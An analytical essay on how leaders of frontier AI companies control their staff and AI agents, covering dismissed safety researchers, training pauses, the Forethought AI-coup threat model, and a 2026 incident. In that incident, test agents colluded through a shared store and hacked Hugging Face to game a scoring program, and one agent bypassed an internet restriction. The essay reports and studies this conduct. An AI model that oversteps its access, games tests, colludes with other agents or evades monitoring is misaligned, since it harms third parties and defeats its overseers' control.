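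OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgave mistakes made in good faith. They declined to give details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

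The researchers denied leaking anything. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

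Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access to the email for recruiting, and the company failed to remove that access when she asked. She says she later opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

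Outsiders cannot settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI may have proof that it cannot publish without revealing the secrets it wants to protect. It may also have enforced a rule against critics that it would not have enforced against others. Both could be true, since people who raise unwelcome concerns can also break rules. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal or spoke as freely to outsiders.

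Their earlier public criticism fits either account. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes Korbak as saying he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. This supports the company's claim that it tolerated dissent, at least until then, but it also means the leaders knew who the dissenters were.

The researchers say the dismissals, and the way OpenAI handled them, have frightened their former colleagues. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, while OpenAI says its staff argue about safety every day. Still, the fear would be reasonable in anyone who did similar work and did not know what the three had done wrong. That fear could stop a protest before it begins,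 as in Granovetter's model.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to exclude outsiders. That had not happened when The Wall Street Journal published its account. By then, OpenAI had run a trial in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

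### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI's leaders dismissed three people in an afternoon, but the company's pauses that summer are better evidence that they could redirect the work of many more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it was using to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The company also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

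Anthropic reported similar steps on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also moved about 150 engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy.

In September OpenAI stopped more work after an agent bypassed a restriction on its internet access. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Soon afterwards, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters.

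These pauses delayed products despite fierce competition, which is evidence that a leader can stop a frontier company. The August pause is especially informative because OpenAI both stopped and restarted its largest planned run when its leaders decided to.

However, this evidence comes largely from the companies' own announcements, which do not show whether some researcher carried on with a small version of the same experiment. Many staff may also have welcomed the orders. According to the three researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the summer's call to pace AI development. A harder test would be an order to stop work that the staff thought safe and important, or a pause long enough for competitors to overtake the company.

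Leaders can change people's assignments and access in a day, and see at once that they have done so. When they move 150 engineers to improve security, it takes much longer to find out how much the move helps, because that depends on what the engineers do in their new jobs.

### Stopping work and changing it

An order to stop is usually easier to enforce than an order to do the same work differently. Suppose a company has 10,000 training environments, the simulated settings in which its models practise tasks. If the leaders shut down the computers that run them, all 10,000 stop. If they order staff to check every environment for ways a model could escape, and staff do this properly 99 per cent of the time, 100 environments will not have been properly checked, and the leaders will not know which. Most organisations could not hope to reach 99 per cent.

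OpenAI's experience fits this reasoning. It paused training in August, strengthened its controls and resumed, and within a month an agent had got past one of its restrictions. This does not mean that anybody disobeyed, since the staff may have followed the new rules exactly and the rules may have been inadequate. Either way, the company was more reliable at stopping the training than at making it safe.

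Leaders can easily enforce an order, whether it stops something or changes it, if they can carry it out at a few points they control and can see whether it has worked. Removing every model's access to the internet by changing one network setting meets this description, but a ban on thinking about a new training method does not. The Forest Service could use its manual to forbid a ranger to sell timber from a certain valley, and anyone could see whether the trees were still there, but it could not so easily make him choose the right trees elsewhere.

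A pause is also expensive, so leaders rarely intend it to last. They use it to make time for changes that depend on many people's care and judgement, and they need those people to report what is going wrong.

### When discipline costs leaders information

Leaders cannot easily tell willing agreement from caution. In *Conforming Employees*, a study of conformity among Forest Service employees, Long recalls a director who wished he knew when his staff agreed with him because he had a good idea and when they agreed because he was the boss. Harsh discipline makes this harder, because it makes cautious employees sound like those who really agree.

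A dismissal that deters employees from reporting problems can greatly reduce what leaders learn. If five employees notice the same fault in a model and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of reporting it, the leaders will hear about it 97 per cent of the time. If a dismissal lowers each employee's chance of reporting it to 10 per cent, the leaders will hear about it 41 per cent of the time. They may then take the drop in complaints as a sign that the company has become safer.

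How far a dismissal deters other employees from speaking up depends on how clearly they can see what it was for. If a company dismisses someone for selling designs to a competitor, a researcher who wants to report a dangerous test result has no reason to worry. If it dismisses someone for a breach of trust that it will not describe, she has to guess whether reporting would count as one. Suppose she would lose shares and salary worth 1,000 if her career ended. If speaking to an auditor carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of that, her expected loss is 1, which she may accept for the sake of safety. If the chance is 1 in 50, her expected loss is 20, which may be enough to keep her silent.

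Leaders can reduce this drawback without giving up control over their secrets. According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic told its staff in October that they should share information with METR's researchers except in certain categories, such as model designs. Employees can follow that rule without guessing how their managers will react. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for similarly clear rules. Rules will not cover everything, because the most important warning may concern a design that nobody is allowed to discuss. The company then needs someone who is cleared to hear the warning and does not depend on the project's success.

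The psychologist Arnold Tannenbaum (1962) argued that leaders need not lose influence when their staff gain it, because the total amount of control in an organisation can vary. Leaders and members can both have a lot of control, or both have little. If an engineer tells a chief executive about a fault and she changes the plan as a result, he has influenced her, and she has more control over what the company does than if he had kept quiet.

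## What changes when AI agents do the work

Most of the methods leaders use to hold an organisation together rely on people wanting something, such as to keep their shares or protect their careers. An AI agent has neither, so leaders have to control it through its training, its instructions and the computers it runs on. If those controls work, a chief executive who replaces her staff with AI agents could have an organisation that follows her more closely than any group of people would. If they fail, she could have thousands of agents that cooperate with one another but not with her.

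### Seizing power with few helpers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar ask what a leader could do with such an obedient workforce. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Anyone who wants to seize power therefore has to win over or frighten many people, any of whom may refuse or give the plan away.

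If a plot needs 200 people, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that somebody does is about 98 per cent. If AI systems that never expose anything do the work of 195 of these people, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

The argument concerns AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025. The AI would have to beat the best human experts at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and control robots that could replace soldiers. Davidson and his co-authors expect competition to push companies and armies to use such systems once they exist.

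Leaders could openly demand that AI agents be loyal to them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under threat from a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey their commander-in-chief, and the makers train them to follow both him and the law without specifying which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots would obey illegal orders from him.

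Leaders could also make AI systems secretly loyal to them. A chief executive whose researchers are AI systems could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would do the same to its successors. Eventually an army might buy robots that pass its security tests and later join a coup, and nobody but the chief executive would need to know about the hidden loyalty. Researchers have already built models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though only to demonstrate that this is possible.

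A leader might also keep the most capable systems to herself, perhaps citing security, and use them to design weapons or hack an army's robots. She might not need to control the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions.

Once in power, a leader who relies on AI agents could replace even her allies. In Bostrom's example of a hundred people who could seize power together, each had a good reason to uphold the existing rules, because the others might shut them out later. A leader who will need nobody once in power has no such reason. But the few people she needs at the start have an especially strong reason to refuse to help her, if they think that far ahead.

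### Safeguards and objections

Forethought wants AI companies to train their models to obey the law and to refuse to plant secret loyalties, and to let independent groups test whether the models do so. It says companies should also audit their models, training data and code for hidden loyalties, and have security that works even against their own executives. They should give several outside bodies access to their most capable systems, so that no small group has sole access. It also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

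Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards, but reply that she could not remove some of them alone, such as government oversight, and that the others might prevent a tempting opportunity from arising. They also think that leaders who do not know which of them would end up with the most power have good reason to agree on limits now.

These safeguards require AI systems to obey orders unless they are illegal, as Aschenbrenner expected generals to do. But a leader may be able to change what is legal. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put his directives first, and the courts allow it under pressure.

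One objection to the whole argument is that a leader would need people for a long time to build the loyal systems, test them and replace soldiers with them, and these people might see where the changes were leading. But the changes need not look like preparations for a coup. In Forethought's example of an AI company, managers train an AI to follow any legal instruction and decide against further ethical limits because these would slow the work down. The managers may mean no harm, but the AI would later help someone who did.

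Rival companies and other branches of government are another obstacle, because they would have AI too. Forethought agrees that the danger is greatest if one project is far ahead, but considers it serious even if several projects are equally advanced.

It is also uncertain whether anyone can make AI systems reliably loyal. Davidson and his co-authors reply that a leader might attempt a coup with systems that only appear loyal, and might succeed before the systems took power for themselves. The unreliability of AI would therefore protect a country only if the leader could tell that the systems were unreliable.

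### How much of the work has passed to AI agents

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) measure how far AI agents have replaced people in AI research and development. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems. They use "handoff" to mean that a company delegates this work to AI agents, along with reviewing it and deciding what to do next. Handoff is complete when AI agents develop their own successors and no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorises any of the work.

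The figures they cite come from the companies themselves.

| Measure | Company's own figure |
|---|---|
| New code at Anthropic written by Claude, November 2026 | Over 90% |
| Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", February 2026 | Under 1% |
| The same, August 2026 | 26% |
| AI agents doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, August 2026 | About 30,000 |
| Days of agent work for each day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation, November 2026 | 5.7 |
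| Records of agent activity that Anthropic's AI monitors flag each week | About 100,000 |
| Flagged records that people at Anthropic read each week | About 50 |

Anthropic says Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. People therefore still oversee the 26 per cent. Anthropic published this measure in September and used its own models for the ratings. The amounts of code and agent work are also a poor guide to how much research gets done, because agents can produce a lot of work that is of little use.

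Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that people read at most about one in a million records of agent activity on the company's most-used internal platform. AI monitors check nearly all of the rest, so having so little human reading is dangerous mainly if the monitors miss things. It would also matter in an emergency, because if an incident raised 5,000 flags and people kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to finish, though a company would presumably try to speed up.

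AI agents have taken over much more of the work than of the decisions. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues say that companies are increasingly handing safety assessments and decisions to release models over to AI agents. They infer this from the growth in work that Claude leads. The evidence better supports their later acknowledgement that people still set the broad direction of research and that senior staff still make the most important decisions about whether to go ahead.

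However, companies have a strong reason to go further, because as people do fewer of the tasks, each one they still do accounts for more of the delay. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI agents learn to do 80 days' worth of it ten times as fast. The project now takes 28 days, and people's work takes up 20 of them. Handing over half of that work cuts the total by about a third, to 19 days. Handing over the rest then cuts it by almost half, to 10 days.

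A leader can also keep the formal right to make every decision but lose real authority over most of them. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if she learns what the options would yield in 5 per cent of cases and her AI agents do in 90 per cent, the agents effectively decide about 86 per cent of cases, even though she signs off every project. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a company could detect this by slipping deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and counting how many its managers reject. American airports test security staff in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons on to their X-ray screens.

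As long as senior staff actually make the main decisions, handing work to AI agents probably increases their control, because it replaces employees who could have refused to carry out those decisions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and started tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart from one another. Each agent had to break into a program by exploiting one particular weakness. Roughly a third of the programs could not be broken into this way, which the test's designers had not intended.

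Agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied four private collections of code.

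Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One explained why it was going ahead: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that declined to take part at all, and none that tried to warn a person. Only a handful considered warning anyone, and some of these wrote that they had no way to do it.

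Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate and agreed the questions with them. It could remove confidential details from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Cotra wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). But the agents were trying to pass a test, and the investigators found few signs that the agents were trying to hide from people.

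Pistillo and colleagues write that incidents in 2026 involved all the leading AI companies, and that AI agents had also tried to break into government websites.

### When OpenAI found out

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out that the company had failed to act on earlier warnings. OpenAI's report gives the following sequence of events.

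| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Got on to the internet without permission during training | A team saw an agent doing this and using a message board |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the shared software store during a hacking test | An alarm went off. Staff traced the activity to the test and found a message board, but advised that the test could continue |
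| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it, and took it offline |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | Hacking tests had resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
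| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | An alarm went off on 19 July. OpenAI found the link the next day and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI announced what had happened |

Some employees therefore knew about a message board weeks before the attack. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or how much it mattered when the company dealt with the failure of the software store in early July. This resembles what happened at NASA, where the people who knew about the damaged seals had judged the damage acceptable. The account of what OpenAI's leaders knew is the company's own, and internal messages might confirm or contradict it.

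Stopping the agents also took time. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 29 July they shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been getting little use. The company took six more days to stop this version because it had missed it, even though it had strong reason to act quickly.

OpenAI can respond much faster when its monitoring works. In another incident, which Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. Stopping the run then took two and a half hours.

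### Whether the agents were a single actor

David Rein, a METR researcher who did not take part in the investigation, called the agents "a complex mini-society of AIs", according to Mother Jones. "Society" describes them better than "single actor", though they cooperate more readily than most human societies do.

The investigators counted 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90 per cent of them quickly joined the attack. Some agents also risked ruining their own results by running experiments to give the others information about the scoring. One wrote, "We should obey collective." The investigators did not notice agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

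These figures make the agents look more united than they were. The 533 had already chosen to cooperate, and most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI started never appeared on the board. Many of the volunteers also gave up little, because they had concluded that they would fail anyway. The agent that first suggested one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it, but cancelled it minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own result too high.

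No single agent directed the rest. A leading coordinator gave roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through others. But the attack on Hugging Face grew from a search that another agent had suggested, and it was not among the coordinator's main priorities. When one agent found a way in, hundreds dropped other projects to join.

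The agents quickly developed rules about who owned a task and who could veto an action. One agent asked whether it could email a researcher to get access to some data, another refused permission on ethical grounds, and the first agent obeyed. In other cases the rules failed. Agents ignored requests to hold off or overwrote one another's work, and one announced a risky step but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages with codes that proved who had sent them. At least one agent still acted on a signed message without checking the code.

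The message board had no formal leadership. Only OpenAI had the right to direct the agents, and they disregarded its limits while cooperating closely with one another. Cohesion, in the sense of conduct that follows the leadership's decisions, was therefore low. OpenAI's employees had similarly united against their own board of directors in 2023. The agents may even have been trying to follow instructions, taking one another's requests as orders. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations.

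The agents also depended on computers that they did not fully control. Around the start of 12 July many of them stopped running at the same time, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked out the rest. The investigators do not know why they stopped. An agent can do nothing once its run ends, whereas employees whose leaders switched off their computers could still meet and talk. But the board outlasted the agents that built it. A later group of agents found it and adopted the practice of signing messages, much as new employees pick up an organisation's routines.

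### Why copies of one model may fail together

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model. Employees have different upbringings, friends and consciences, so somebody may object even when most of them go along with something wrong. Copies of a model have had the same training, so any weakness that training left in one copy is present in all of them.

Suppose the AI workers in the earlier example are not perfectly loyal, and their model has the same 2 per cent chance as a person of exposing the plot. If all 195 copies act alike, they add only one independent decision to those of the five people, so the chance of exposure rises from about 10 to about 11 per cent. With 195 human workers instead, it would rise to 98 per cent. But if training makes the model 90 per cent likely to expose the plot, the overall chance is about 91 per cent. Training one model well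 can therefore replace the protection that many independent people gave, but a single mistake in the training can remove it.

Copies do not always act alike, since they have different tasks and see different messages. One agent declined to attack Hugging Face while hundreds of others took part. But similar agents may influence one another more strongly than people do. In Granovetter's model, a protest can stop partway because people wait for different numbers of others to join. Ten copies that all wait for three others will never start, but if they all wait for one, a single agent that starts independently will bring in the other nine. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents that had only just found the message board joined in very quickly.

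The agents also shared a mistaken belief, drawn from a published paper about the test, that the scoring program would check how they had got their answers. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers, but they spent days trying to get round a check that OpenAI was not using. A more varied group might have questioned this belief sooner. However, each agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so an agent that succeeded could not easily have told the others.

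Using more than one model does not necessarily provide an independent check. Most of the remaining 5 per cent or so of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI offers to the public, and they also joined the attack. Because both models came from the same company, this is only weak evidence against Forethought's proposal that armies buy AI from several suppliers.

Shared weaknesses can also affect what leaders learn. The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first analysis might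 have made the behaviour sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.
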